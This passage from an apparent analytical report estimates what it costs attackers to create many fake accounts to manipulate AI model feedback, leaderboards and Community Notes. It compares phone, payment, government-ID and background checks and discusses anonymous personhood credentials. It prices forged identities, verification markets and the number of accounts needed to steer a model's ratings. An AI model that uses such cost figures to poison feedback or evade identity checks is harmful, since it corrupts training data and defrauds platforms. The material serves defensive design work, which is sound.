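With the prices from the Google study, K is 14 cents, c is 0.57 cents and m is at least five. An account with its own number costs 14.57 cents, and one that shares a number costs 3.37 cents. A platform that assumed one number per account would overestimate the attacker's cost by a factor of 4.3. If a SIM card costs 42 cents, the top of the reported range, the overestimate falls to a factor of 1.6, because buying single codes at 14 cents becomes a competitive alternative to sharing.

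The cheapest remedy in Maleki and colleagues' model is a limit on accounts per number. With SIM cards at 42 cents, a limit of three raises the price of 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74 and costs nothing extra for a person with one account. With SIM cards at 14 cents, the limit has to be one. Maleki and colleagues also tried current US code prices from the Cambridge index and again found that the limit had to be one. That calculation relies on SIM prices from 2013–2014, so it is only a rough guide. It also considers one platform at a time. Even if every platform allowed only one account per number, a vendor could use the same SIM card once on each of several hundred platforms.

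### Community Notes, where raters need a phone number

X's Community Notes is one of the few large rating systems that require a phone number and have published their data. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. An X representative told Canadian MPs that the programme had 800,000 contributors, each with a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, according to openparliament.ca. When the programme was called Birdwatch, Twitter also required the number to come from a trusted carrier and not to belong to another contributor, according to its guide *Signing up*. The trusted-carrier rule can exclude honest people, and TechCrunch reported that many applicants complained that X did not accept their network. Meta's version is looser and accepts two-factor authentication,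 an extra login step, in place of a verified number, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. Two-factor authentication protects an account from theft but is weak evidence of how many accounts its owner has.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost of an attack on X's Community Notes. Four of the seven researchers worked on Community Notes at X's owner, xAI. In simulations on real data, they found that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could reach the threshold for public display with fewer than ten extra ratings. They priced the phone requirement at $3 per account per month, the cost of a cheap US prepaid plan, and each rating at five cents of labour. Ten accounts and ten ratings would therefore cost $30.50, $30 of it for the phone plans.

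The true figure could be higher or lower. An attacker who opened new accounts and kept the phone plans through the six-month wait would spend $180 on plans. But the Cambridge index lists an average price of ten cents for a single X verification, and Selvam and colleagues did not test whether numbers from that market satisfy the trusted-carrier rule. They also simulated only the core of the algorithm, without X's other defences, such as its search for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together.

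Suppressing a whole category of notes would take far more accounts. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), a coordinated group could block every helpful note with a particular slant once it made up about 20% of raters. If all 800,000 contributors were active and honest, the group would need 200,000 accounts, which would cost $600,000 a month at $3 per account per month. Many contributors are presumably inactive, so the group would need fewer accounts than that.

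X responded to the cheaper attack by adding a second score for each note, calculated from only the ratings that it asked contributors to give. It holds a note back if this score differs too much from the usual one. X did not make phone verification stricter. An attacker can no longer rely on accounts that seek out the target note, because X may not ask them about it. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of users, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost of phone plans from $30 to $3,000. Honest contributors pay nothing more. An AI developer could do the same by choosing at random which users to ask for a comparison and giving less weight to feedback it didn't request.

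### What the attacker gets back from a payment check

A platform can also require a payment. How much this deters an attacker depends on whether the attacker gets the money back and whether they have to pay again.

| Check | Does the attacker get the money back? | Does the cost recur? | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | No, though the seller can reuse the SIM | Only if the platform checks again | $0.10 (UK) to $4.93 (Japan) |
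| Card on file | Yes, if the platform only places a hold | No | Access to another card |
| X's trial fee | No | Every year | $1 |
| ChatGPT subscription | No, but the attacker gets to use it | Every month | $8 to $200 |
| Payout to a bank account in the rater's name | Nothing to pay in advance | With every payment | A share of the earnings |

Of these checks, requiring a card on file adds the least to the price of an account. The platform stores the card's details or places a small temporary hold to confirm that the card works. An attacker who can use the same card for 50 accounts pays nothing for any of them. If the platform accepts each card only once, the number of accounts depends on how many cards the attacker can get, and banks decide that, not the platform.

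In October 2023, X began a trial that required new users in New Zealand and the Philippines to verify a phone number and then pay $1 a year before they could post, like or reply on the website (X, *Not A Bot*, 2023). People who declined could still read posts and follow accounts. X told Fortune (2023) that the fee was meant to reduce spam and was not a source of profit. Existing users were exempt, so someone who already had spare accounts paid nothing. X promised to share results soon, but its page on the trial gives none.

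A one-dollar fee would raise a buyer's price for verifying an X account from ten cents to $1.10, but a fee that size would do little to protect a leaderboard. The gambler with $10,000 at stake would pay $567 for 450 accounts instead of $117, and would still make a large profit. A fee of $22 per account would remove the profit, but few visitors would pay that to vote on chatbots.

Subscriptions can cost this much because people want the service they are paying for. CostBench's *OpenAI pricing verification* (2026) lists ChatGPT plans at $8, $20, $100 and $200 a month. If OpenAI trained only on feedback from subscribers and used at most ten ratings from each, the 20 accounts needed for the MIT attack would cost $160 on the cheapest plan or $400 on the $20 plan. Honest subscribers would pay nothing extra to give feedback, but OpenAI would lose the opinions of everyone on the free plan, who may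 want different things from a chatbot. The attacker also needs to subscribe only long enough to submit the ratings, so a quick attack would require just one monthly payment per account.

A vendor can insist on sending a paid rater's money to a bank account in the rater's verified name, which is useful because the bank has normally verified its customer already. Someone who works under another person's name then depends on that person to pass on the money. The man in Kenya with the rented Canadian account said he got half the pay, which at $15 an hour would cost him $750 over 100 hours. No phone check adds nearly that much, and the cost grows with the amount of work. But the check works only on people who want the pay, since a rater who is trying to steer a model could let the account's owner keep all of it.

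### When proof of payment is only a claim

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains and recording feedback about them. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner or operator. Reviewers may attach proof that they paid for the agent's services, but the system neither requires the proof nor checks it.

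The researchers looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing which account had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, and flagged groups with a common source. On Base, the busiest of the three blockchains for feedback, they flagged 713 of the 770 records that declared a payment proof (92.6%), and the same percentage of the 121,970 records with no evidence of any interaction. By this measure, records with a declared proof were no more likely to be genuine. However, the measure is crude. It flagged 90.6% of all reviewers on Base, and a common source of funds does not prove a common owner, since a company might fund wallets for many separate customers.

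Xiong and colleagues attribute the result to reviewers being able to write anything in the proof field. Their own data suggest that the main problem was instead that the records did not show whether the money had reached the agent under review. Of the 770 proofs, 669 contained a code that identified a specific payment, and these payments seem to have been real. But 668 of them had gone into a single shared escrow account, which holds a customer's money until the work is done.

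The researchers recommend that the system confirm a payment to the rated agent's registered wallet before it accepts feedback. This would exclude most current reviewers, since at most 6.2% of those on Base had ever made a payment of the relevant kind. It would also raise the cost of a false review from a median of $0.0027 in transaction fees. But someone promoting their own agent could pay it from a second wallet and get the money back, minus any fees. A verified payment therefore deters most when it goes to someone the attacker doesn't control, because the attacker can't recover it. A fee paid to a leaderboard meets that condition even when the voter works for one of the companies on it.

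## How well do government ID and vendor background checks establish who a rater is?

A platform that asks for a passport relies on a much stricter authority than one that asks for a phone number or bank card. Governments try to give each person a single legal identity, whereas phone companies and banks will give one customer several numbers or cards. But the platform usually doesn't meet the applicant in person. It has to use images from a camera the applicant controls to decide whether the document is real, whether its owner is present and whether that owner already has an account.

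### From a photographed card to an approved account

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US government's standards institute, set out how a remote identity check should work and how many errors it may make. NIST wrote them mainly for federal agencies and the companies that verify identities for them. Data vendors don't have to follow the guidelines, but they are a useful standard for comparison.

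The applicant starts by photographing a passport, driver's licence or national ID card. The software should take the picture live, so that nobody can upload an edited file. To judge whether the document is genuine, the software then looks for security features and signs of tampering, and compares the printed details with those in the barcode or machine-readable lines. The standard for these tests is fairly low, since NIST allows software to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and to reject up to 10% of real ones.

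Checking a chip or a database gives better evidence that a document is real. Many passports carry a chip with data that the issuing government has digitally signed, and a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the data. Without a chip, the checker can look up the applicant's details in the issuer's records, or in another regulated source that draws on them. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators runs a look-up service for US driver's licences. NIST requires a look-up at its lowest level of assurance, and at higher levels it accepts a verified signature instead. The checker must also confirm that the person is not dead. A forged card with an invented number should fail the look-up, but one that copies a real person's details may pass.

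The applicant then takes a selfie, often a short video. A liveness check tests whether the selfie comes from a living person rather than a photograph, mask or generated video. In testing, the check must let through fewer than 7% of impostors. To link the applicant to the document, software then compares the selfie with the document's photo. The software may wrongly match at most one in 10,000 pairs of different people and wrongly reject at most one in 100 genuine applicants.

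Multiplying these error rates together would understate how much fraud gets through, because each check catches only some kinds of fraud and an attacker can choose the kind that faces the weaker tests. If someone forges a licence with an invented name and their own photograph, the liveness check and face comparison will correctly pass them, so only the document tests or the look-up could catch the forgery. A stolen passport is a real document that matches the records, so catching its user depends entirely on the selfie checks.

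### Whether the applicant is new

Someone could pass every step so far twice with the same genuine passport and open two accounts. Preventing this requires deduplication, which compares each new applicant with everyone already enrolled. Many identity checks omit it.

A simple way to detect people with more than one account is to record document numbers and reject any number that has already been used. This misses a person who uses a passport for one account and a driver's licence for the other, or who has passports from two countries. Comparing names and birth dates would catch many of these people but would also flag some different people who share both.

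A platform can instead search for the applicant's face among all the faces it has on file. NIST permits this but doesn't require it. A provider that does it must first assess the privacy risk, and must wrongly match the applicant to another person in no more than one search in 1,000. A staff member must review the result before the provider turns anyone away, since the match could be a twin.

That limit is harder to meet than it sounds. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, and the platform has N people on file, the chance of at least one false match in a search is about

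1 − (1 − f)^N

assuming that the comparisons are independent. An f of one in 10,000 is good enough to compare a selfie with a passport. On a platform with 100,000 raters, it would produce about ten false matches for every new applicant. To keep false alarms to one search in 1,000, f would have to be about one in 100 million. The platform would then have to demand a much closer resemblance before it called two images the same person, and would miss more real duplicates.

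Even perfect deduplication covers only one company's records. If a rater has one honest account at each of five data vendors, a developer that buys from all five counts that rater as five people. Several vendors use the same identity company, which could in principle search for a face across all of them, but this would pool the biometric data of people who signed up with separate firms.

### What the assurance levels require

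NIST grades identity checks by the evidence they require. "Fair" evidence includes a bank or mobile phone account whose provider verified the customer. "Strong" evidence also has a photograph or other biometric and comes from an issuer under public oversight. "Superior" evidence adds digitally signed data, and the issuer must have enrolled the person in a supervised process.

| Level | Evidence | How the checker links it to the applicant | Place |
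|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One item of any grade | A returned code, an account login, a small bank transfer or a face comparison | Remote or in person |
| 2 | One fair and one strong item, two strong items, or one superior item | Similar methods with stricter conditions, applied to every item if the check is remote | Remote or in person |
| 3 | As for level 2, plus a biometric sample that the checker keeps | A comparison of the applicant with the photo or biometric on the strongest item | In person or at a supervised kiosk |

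A photographed driver's licence and a selfie are only enough evidence for NIST's level 1. A phone account in the applicant's name could be the second piece of evidence needed for level 2, but texting a code to the phone is not enough. NIST also expects the checker to confirm the account holder's details with the phone company or another reliable source. Level 3 would make mass enrolment slow and risky for an attacker, who would need a different person to appear each time, but it would be impractical for a vendor that recruits raters around the world.

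### What data vendors ask of raters

Data vendors use very similar identity checks. Mercor's *Complete ID Verification*, Handshake AI's *Identity Verification* and Mindrift's *Let's get real* all direct raters to Persona, a US identity verification company, to photograph a government ID and take a selfie. Mercor asks for a short video of the rater turning their head left and right, and it rejects photographs of an ID displayed on a screen. OneForma also asks for proof of address for some jobs, and it lets raters reuse an ID they have already saved with Persona.

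AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier asks raters for a phone number, ID, tax details and a payment account, usually with PayPal. EBIT, whose help centre gives guidance to Outlier workers, says the ID check exists because people had misused accounts through VPNs, which hide a user's real location, though EBIT may not know all of Outlier's reasons. An ID check can show which country issued a document, but the document's owner may live elsewhere. Persona reads a country from the applicant's internet address when it prepares Mercor's address form. With the residential proxy from AlgorithmWatch's experiment, it would probably have read that country as Spain.

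At some vendors, the payment company also checks raters' identities. Mercor's raters go through a check by Stripe as well as Mercor's own, so a false identity has to get past two companies. Handshake AI's *Troubleshooting Persona identity verification* lists three reasons for the company's check: confirming who each worker is, protecting workers from fraud and impersonation, and meeting compliance requirements for paid work. A vendor would need to do much of this even if nobody tried to manipulate a model.

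Few vendors check a rater's identity again after the rater has joined. Handshake AI requires its check only once, Mindrift promises not to repeat its check, and Mercor asks again only if circumstances require it. The *Verifying your identity FAQ* from Prolific, a panel that recruits participants for online studies, describes a similar initial check, run through Onfido, a company owned by the US security firm Entrust. But Prolific also asks for short face scans from time to time after that. A participant who misses the deadline for a scan loses access to new studies and, Prolific warns, has to repeat the phone, ID and onboarding steps. These scans are mainly useful against people who share or sell a genuine account.

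Prolific is also more open than most about its numbers. It invites 13% of the people on its waiting list to proceed, and 55% of those pass onboarding, so about seven in 100 get in. The other 93 are not all impostors, because onboarding also tests for careless work and misuse of AI. Prolific quotes a false acceptance rate of 0.01% for its identity check, the same as NIST's limit for false face matches. This rate doesn't measure how many participants have two accounts. To prevent duplicate accounts, Prolific lists "IP validation and deduplication", which suggests that it relies at least partly on internet addresses. Such a check can wrongly flag honest housemates who share an address and miss one person who uses a proxy.

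Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years one of the best-known crowdwork sites, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *FAQs*. Its rules addressed duplicate accounts unusually directly. The site's *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* explains that US workers filled in an online questionnaire called a "tax interview" and supplied identification, which staff reviewed individually. Amazon also used phone verification to help keep each account unique and ran periodic audits for false, reused or cloned identities. The audits were probably more useful than the phone verification, because a person can cheaply get another phone number verified.

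### What a background check adds

A background check takes a name that someone else has already verified and looks up that person's past. Mercor uses two outside companies, Zinc and Certn, to search criminal records, sanctions lists, terrorism and money-laundering watchlists, and adverse media reports. Depending on the job and country, they may also search civil lawsuits and professional disciplinary records. Raters must list every address from the past seven years, and a pass is valid for five years. iMerit's *Background Check* is only a criminal record search, and it applies to everyone the company calls a "Scholar". Anyone who refuses loses access to iMerit's platforms. Handshake AI requires a background check only for some projects.

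These searches may help a vendor decide whom to trust with a client's confidential material. They are less useful for judging whether someone will rate honestly, since a person who wants to promote one chatbot over another may never have broken a law.

An employment or education check would be more relevant to the data, because developers pay more for a physician's judgment than for a layperson's. It isn't clear whether Mercor runs one, because its identity guide lists employment and education history as part of the background check, but its background check policy describes criminal, regulatory and legal searches. Even a verified medical licence would not show whether the physician has a second account.

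A background check does little to confirm that the applicant is the person being checked. If someone applies with a stolen identity, the check covers the victim's past, and most victims have no criminal record. An invented person has no convictions either. The seven-year address history is probably the hardest part to invent, because the addresses must be verifiable and each country listed can lead to a separate record check.

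The extra work does make each additional account slower and more expensive to open. Mercor says that most checks through Certn take five to seven business days, and it doesn't reimburse raters for documents they have to buy. Someone with ten false identities would face those delays and costs ten times, but honest raters also face them before they earn anything.

People with false identities have passed real hiring processes, even though employers have a stronger reason than data vendors to examine applicants. The FBI has documented North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities, fraudulent accounts and AI-generated video to gain trusted access to organisations, according to a summary by Shufti (2026), a company that sells identity checks. These cases do not show how often this happens or which checks each employer made, but they weaken the case for relying on a video interview. NIST wants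 trained staff who run a live video check to ask for unexpected movements and watch for signs of manipulation, and an ordinary recruiter may do neither.

### What AI products ask of users

Anthropic asks some users of its chatbot Claude for a physical government-issued photo ID, and sometimes for a live selfie. Persona carries out the verification. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or during a routine integrity, safety or compliance check. Anthropic says it verifies identity to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law.

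OpenAI asks for identity verification, business verification or both before it gives access to certain products, features and models, according to its *API Organization Verification*. The identity check again requires a physical ID and may include a selfie. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* lists the reasons as compliance, security and confirming that people are eligible to use its services. Neither company presents its check as a way to protect feedback.

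OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. The rule has become stricter since OpenAI introduced the scheme in April 2025, when one ID could verify a new organisation every 90 days (Gülen, 2025). It would limit extra votes only if OpenAI counted feedback from verified accounts alone, because people who fail the check keep their existing access, and a person can have one verified account and several unverified ones.

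Anthropic may have less freedom to give more weight to feedback from users who pass its identity check. It promises to use verification data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its legal and safety obligations. Using even the fact that a user passed for this purpose might not fit that promise.

Both companies accept physical driver's licences but not digital ones, even though NIST ranks digitally signed evidence above a card that software can only inspect by camera. The companies may want one procedure that works in many countries, where most people still have only a physical document.

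### What the evidence on forgery shows

Much of the evidence on forged identities comes from companies that sell protection against them. Persona (2026) examined just over 27 million selfies from early 2026 that its software had rejected for fraud-related reasons. In 86.2% of cases, someone had held a false image or video up to the camera or worn a mask. The rest were injection attacks, which replace the camera's stream with other footage. About 23.5% of the rejected selfies contained AI-generated content.

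Persona has a commercial interest in making fraud look common, but its main finding makes deepfakes look less important than many headlines do. A larger problem is that its numbers cover only the attempts it caught. If AI-generated faces pass more often than other fakes, their share of successful frauds could be much higher than 23.5%. Persona also counts attempts rather than people, so a gang that tries 100,000 times is counted 100,000 times. An honest person whom the software wrongly suspects is counted as a fraudster.

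Other vendors' figures show document fraud falling and synthetic identities rising, and both could be true because they measure different things. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* puts document fraud at 2.5%, the lowest rate in the report's eight-year history. Synthetic identities combine real and invented details into a person who doesn't exist. They featured in 11% of frauds in 2025, eight times the 2024 level, according to LexisNexis Risk Solutions figures in Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026). Detected forgeries could have fallen because there are fewer of them or because more are going unnoticed. An eightfold rise in one year could partly reflect a change in how LexisNexis finds or classifies synthetic identities.

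*An AI Fraud Kingpin's Confessions* (Cox, 2026) is about Yuriy Nazarenko, who created OnlyFake, a website that sold AI-made images of identity documents. When Nazarenko pleaded guilty, the US Justice Department said that the site had made more than $1 million by selling IDs at $15 each. If every customer paid that price, it sold more than 66,000. Nazarenko also told Cox that North Korean IT workers had used the site. The sales show that such images were cheap and in demand, but not how many passed an identity check. A platform that requires a live photo of the physical document should be harder to fool with an image than one that accepts an uploaded file.

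There are some signs that good checks hinder forgers. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports that users of Chinese-language forums criticise the quality of AI-made documents for Claude's identity check and warn that the sites selling these documents may be collecting customers' photographs. Some sellers instead advertise accounts that real people have verified, though nobody has independently confirmed the most striking story about how they recruit those people.

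### What a false identity costs

Persona has seen packages of personal details, documents and video selfies on sale for $12. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reported that complete synthetic identities were advertised for as little as $200, though an advertisement is not evidence that the identity works.

AMLTRIX, a group of anti-money-laundering experts, took its prices from a survey of 25 dark web marketplaces, according to The Independent's *How your entire identity could be sold for £30*. Biometric Update, which also reports AMLTRIX's prices, says some of the most expensive listings, such as passports at more than $2,500, are often scams aimed at other criminals.

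| What the seller offers | Reported price | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details, documents and video selfies | $12 | Persona |
| AI-made image of an ID | $15 | US Justice Department |
| UK identity | $30–$35 | AMLTRIX |
| US identity | $45–$100 | AMLTRIX |
| Complete synthetic identity | From $200 | Fadilpašić |
| Cryptocurrency account that has already passed an identity check | $200–$400 | AMLTRIX |

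AMLTRIX puts the price of a verified cryptocurrency account at almost ten times that of the raw identity data, and attributes the difference to how often criminals fail biometric checks. If sellers create these accounts from bought identities and at least cover their costs, they can use no more than about ten identities per account, so at least about one attempt in ten succeeds. This estimate is rough because some sellers may pay real people to open the accounts, and a cryptocurrency account has uses that a rating account does not.

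An attacker who buys false identities at x dollars each and passes the check with probability q pays an average of x/q per approved account. If a $15 forgery passed one time in ten, the highest rate NIST allows for document-checking software, each approved account would cost an average of $150. Checking official records could raise that cost a great deal. Letting the same person try repeatedly would lower it if later attempts were more likely to pass.

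Even $150 is far more than the 26 cents for a US phone check, and it would deter some attackers. The gambler with $10,000 at stake, for example, could afford only about $21 per account. At $12 per identity package, the attack would be profitable only if more than 56% of the packages passed.

A paid rater who earns an extra $15 an hour would recover $150 in ten hours and $400 in less than 27. Someone who wants to steer a model rather than earn money would need 20 accounts to repeat the MIT attack under a limit of ten ratings per account, which would cost $3,000 at $150 each. That might deter a prankster, but a company or government could easily afford it.

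## How could a person prove they are unique without giving a name?

To limit each person to one account, a leaderboard's operator only needs to know whether a new applicant already has one, and a passport reveals far more than that. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on credentials that can prove this kind of fact without revealing the applicant's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) applies that work to the problem of AI accounts that pass for people. Its 32 authors include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper discloses that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, a system based on iris scans, but it does not endorse World ID or any other product.

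### What a personhood credential promises

A personhood credential is a digital credential that proves its holder is a person and reveals nothing else. An issuer, such as a government office or a non-profit, gives it out, and any website that trusts the issuer can accept it.

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for personhood credentials. First, the issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential, and must either let credentials expire or periodically check that the original holders still have them. Second, the holder must appear at each website under a pseudonym that nobody can connect to the holder's pseudonyms elsewhere, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

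They expect such credentials to survive better AI because AI can't pass as a person in the physical world or forge sound cryptography. The physical barrier only helps if enrolment depends on a physical step somewhere. An issuer can accept a passport as evidence that its holder once went through an in-person process, but some passports are stolen or borrowed. The cryptography relies on mathematical problems that no person or machine is known to be able to solve efficiently, but an attacker can get around it by exploiting a bug in the phone software or stealing the issuer's signing key. Neither barrier stops a person from enrolling honestly and then letting a chatbot do the rating.

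### From enrolment to a ban

Suppose a leaderboard accepts credentials from a national ID office, and a woman in Lyon wants to vote. She scans the chip in her ID card with her phone. The office checks that nobody has used the card to get a credential before. Her phone generates a long, secret random number, s, and computes a matching public key. The office lets her add exactly one key to a public list of valid keys. It can record that her card has been used without recording which key is hers.

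When she signs up to the leaderboard, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she knows the secret behind one of the keys on the list. The proof convinces the site that this is true without revealing anything else. Her phone also sends a service-specific pseudonym, a code it computes from her secret and the site's name. The proof also shows that the phone computed the code this way, so she can't make one up.

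The site looks for the code in its database and opens an account if the code is new. If she returns with another email address and a borrowed laptop, her phone computes the same code and the site recognises it. The site can allow each code one vote per pair of answers, or 100 actions in all. If it bans her for cheating, it keeps her code on a blocklist so that she can't rejoin with a new email address. The site never receives her name unless she types it into a prompt.

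The gambler who needed 450 accounts to move a model to first place would now need the credentials of 450 people. The price of those credentials depends mostly on how many people would sell or lend theirs.

### Why two sites can't compare codes

Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, propose a formula for the European Union's digital identity wallets. In simplified notation, it is

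code = F(s, service name, i)

F is a one-way function. Anyone who knows s can quickly compute the code, but nobody can feasibly recover s from the code. The site limits how many accounts a person may have by choosing which values of the counter i to accept. If it accepts only i = 1, each person gets one code. If it accepts 1, 2 and 3, each person gets three codes, and the site can't tell that they belong to the same person.

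If two sites compare their databases, they see different codes for the same woman because the service name is part of the calculation. To link the codes, they would have to guess her secret s, which is too long to guess. A code made from her passport number would be much weaker, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer could run them all through the function F to find the one that produced her code.

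Mayrhofer and colleagues define this privacy with a game. A site picks two users, Alice and Bob, and receives a code from one of them, chosen by a coin flip. It may ask both for their codes under any other service names or counters. The scheme is private if the site, even with the issuer's help, can't correctly guess which of them sent the code much more than half the time.

The proof can be quite short. One version uses a number system in which it is easy to raise a number to a power but infeasible to recover the exponent. Let g be a number that everyone knows, and h a number computed from the site's name. The holder's public key is X = g^s and her code at the site is N = h^s. Her phone proves that both contain the same secret as follows:

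1. The phone picks a new random number r and sends g^r and h^r.
2. The site replies with a random number c.
3. The phone sends z = r + c × s.
4. The site checks that g^z = g^r × X^c and that h^z = h^r × N^c.

Both equations hold if the phone used the same s throughout. Someone who doesn't know s could prepare values that work for one particular c, but the site chooses from so many values of c that this would almost certainly fail. The answer z doesn't reveal s, because the random r masks it. This short version shows X to the site, and X would identify her wherever she used it. A full system therefore also hides X and proves only that it is on the issuer's list.

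Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that a quantum computer could one day recover s from this kind of code, allowing someone who had kept old databases to connect votes cast years earlier. They also describe a version built on an ordinary hash function, which doesn't rely on the same mathematical problem but needs a more complicated proof. In either version, the phone has to check which site it is connected to. Otherwise, one site could request the code that belongs to another and use it to link the person's accounts on the two sites.

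### Who decides that an applicant is new?

This cryptography can prove that a person is unique only if the issuer has given each person just one credential. If the woman in Lyon can enrol twice, she has two secrets and two valid codes at every site. Issuers have four main ways to prevent this.

| Method | How the issuer detects a second enrolment | How someone might still get two credentials |
|---|---|---|
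| Government records | The ID number has already been used | A second nationality, or a corrupt official |
| Biometrics | The iris, face or fingerprint matches someone already enrolled | A missed match, or an artificial copy |
| Social vouching | Existing members vouch for newcomers | Separate circles of friends |
| Simultaneous events | Nobody can be in two rooms at once | Joining the queue twice, or dishonest organisers |

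Government records require the least new work because states have already verified people's identities. A credential based on a document is about as hard to get twice as the document itself, so a passport is a better basis than a library card.

Biometrics can work for people who have no identity documents, but the issuer needs trustworthy cameras and accurate deduplication. It must also make sure the credential goes to the person who passed the duplicate check. *BioBind* (2026) tries to secure this last step.

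Social vouching can show that a person exists, but it is much worse at showing that the person hasn't already registered. A man's colleagues may vouch for him under one name and his old school friends under another, all in good faith. Douceur describes a similar problem with participants who collude.

Simultaneous events need neither documents nor biometrics. Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues designed them in *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017) for a cryptocurrency that would give every participant the same chance to create new coins. People gather at an announced place, and the organisers close the doors at a set time, after which people may leave but not enter. Each attendee brings a public key made for the occasion and walks past the organisers, who record the key and stamp the attendee's hand with ink. The attendee then goes into a second room and can't return to the first. Observers film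 everything to catch anyone who tries to collect two tokens, or an organiser who refuses to give one. Attendees may cover their faces, and nobody asks for a name.

The attendees have to trust only one of the organisers and one of the organisers' computers, and they don't need to know which. To serve several regions, the organisers would hold events at nearly the same time in places too far apart for anyone to attend two.

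This method is hard to scale. If the queue moved at ten seconds per person, 1,000 people would take almost three hours. Admitting the roughly 477,000 users in Huang and colleagues' leaderboard data would take about 477 events of that size, all held at about the same time and repeated whenever the tokens expired. A ban would also last only as long as the token, because a cheat could bring a new key to the next event. Hardly anyone would queue for three hours to vote on chatbots, but the method might suit a panel of a few hundred people who advise a developer in one city.

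### Five issuers can mean five accounts

Each issuer prevents duplicates only among its own credentials. If a site accepts several issuers, a person can enrol with all of them. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, puts the resulting limit into a formula. If issuer j allows each person k_j identities per period, one person can hold at most

k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n

identities on a site that accepts n issuers. With five issuers and one identity from each, the limit is five.

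This matters even if almost all honest people have only one credential, because attackers will collect as many as they can. The MIT attack needed 20 accounts under a limit of ten ratings each. With five credentials per person, four people could supply those accounts, and the gambler would need 90 people instead of 450.

The site could cut the limit to two ratings per credential, so that nobody could submit more than ten. But the rule would give more influence to people with more credentials, since someone with five could submit ten ratings while an honest user with one could submit only two.

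Adler and colleagues suggest choosing issuers whose eligibility rules barely overlap. If five countries each enrol only their own residents, few people will qualify for more than one credential, although one person could in theory hold five. Issuers that rely on the same document could also check privately whether another issuer had already accepted it. That would remove the duplicates, but some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid dealing with another.

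Despite these difficulties, Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one. A single issuer could exclude anyone it chose, and people who objected to its methods would have no alternative. They accept that a person might hold three credentials, which is far less useful to an attacker than 100.

### Lost phones and stolen secrets

If the woman in Lyon loses her phone, she loses her secret, s. The office could issue a new credential, but a new secret would give her a new code at every site. She could then vote a second time on the leaderboard, or return to it if it had banned her. Anyone who wanted another account could claim to have lost a phone.

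Mayrhofer and colleagues would let her move the secret to a new phone and have the issuer refuse any other secret. The issuer can do this without seeing the secret. It stores a commitment, a value that fixes the secret without revealing it, and checks that the new credential matches. But if she can back up the secret, somebody can steal it. The thief could compute her code for any site and, with access to the site's records, find everything she had done there, including before the theft. A separate key locked inside the phone can stop the thief from voting as her, but it can't restore her privacy.

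An issuer that keeps no link between people and credentials doesn't know which credential to cancel when someone reports a loss. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or short expiry dates, so that an honest person soon gets a replacement anyway. They also think an imperfect recovery process may be acceptable for the sake of privacy. This seems right for a leaderboard, because missing a few months of votes does little harm. However, bans and voting limits might reset each time credentials expired.

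### Is one identity per person a good idea?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) that a strict limit of one identity per person does harm even when the cryptography works perfectly. An ordinary person can now get about five Google accounts and keep an anonymous profile separate from a public one. Buterin expects that if social media companies required a credential, most would give each person a single code and therefore a single account, leaving people with less practical anonymity than they have now.

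Buterin also worries about coercion. A government or employer could demand that someone reveal the secret s, and then see that person's account at every service. Raising the fixed limit on identities doesn't solve this, because an official who knows that everyone has five can demand all five. Designers could make the code depend on a calculation that the user and the service perform together, so the user couldn't prove which account was theirs without the service's help. Buterin thinks this would make coercion harder but wouldn't end it.

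Being limited to one account matters less for ratings than for social media, because nobody has a good claim to two votes on the same pair of answers and a rating account has no public profile. But prompts can reveal a lot about the person who writes them. If each person has a permanent code, a leaderboard could connect someone's medical questions with their work documents, and a few such details may be enough to identify them.

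A site could avoid this by using the counter, i, in Mayrhofer and colleagues' formula. If it added the month to the service name and accepted values of i from 1 to 10, each person would get ten codes a month, each good for one vote, and the site couldn't tell which codes belonged to the same person. The site would still limit votes per person, but it would lose much of its ability to detect cheats, because Huang and colleagues' statistical test needs a series of votes from one account and banning a code that works only once achieves nothing. A site that trusts its voting limit might accept this, but one that expects people to rent out their credentials probably should not.

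Buterin proposes that N identities should ideally cost an amount proportional to N². An actor who is N times as rich as another can buy N times as many votes and also gains N times as much from each vote, so the total benefit grows with N². At a base price of five cents, three accounts would cost 45 cents. The gambler's 450 accounts would cost $10,125, which is more than the $10,000 prize. At a flat five cents each, they would cost $22.50.

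A seller can charge prices like these only if it knows that 450 buyers are one person, and a site doesn't know that. Buterin therefore recommends "pluralistic identity", in which no issuer dominates. People might vouch for one another, as in the online network Circles, or websites might accept many kinds of ID, as most do now. Someone who already has a passport and a phone account must work harder to get a third kind of ID, and harder still to get a fourth, so the effort rises faster than the number of identities. If one system wrongly rejects someone, they can also use another. These benefits disappear if any single ID comes close to universal use.

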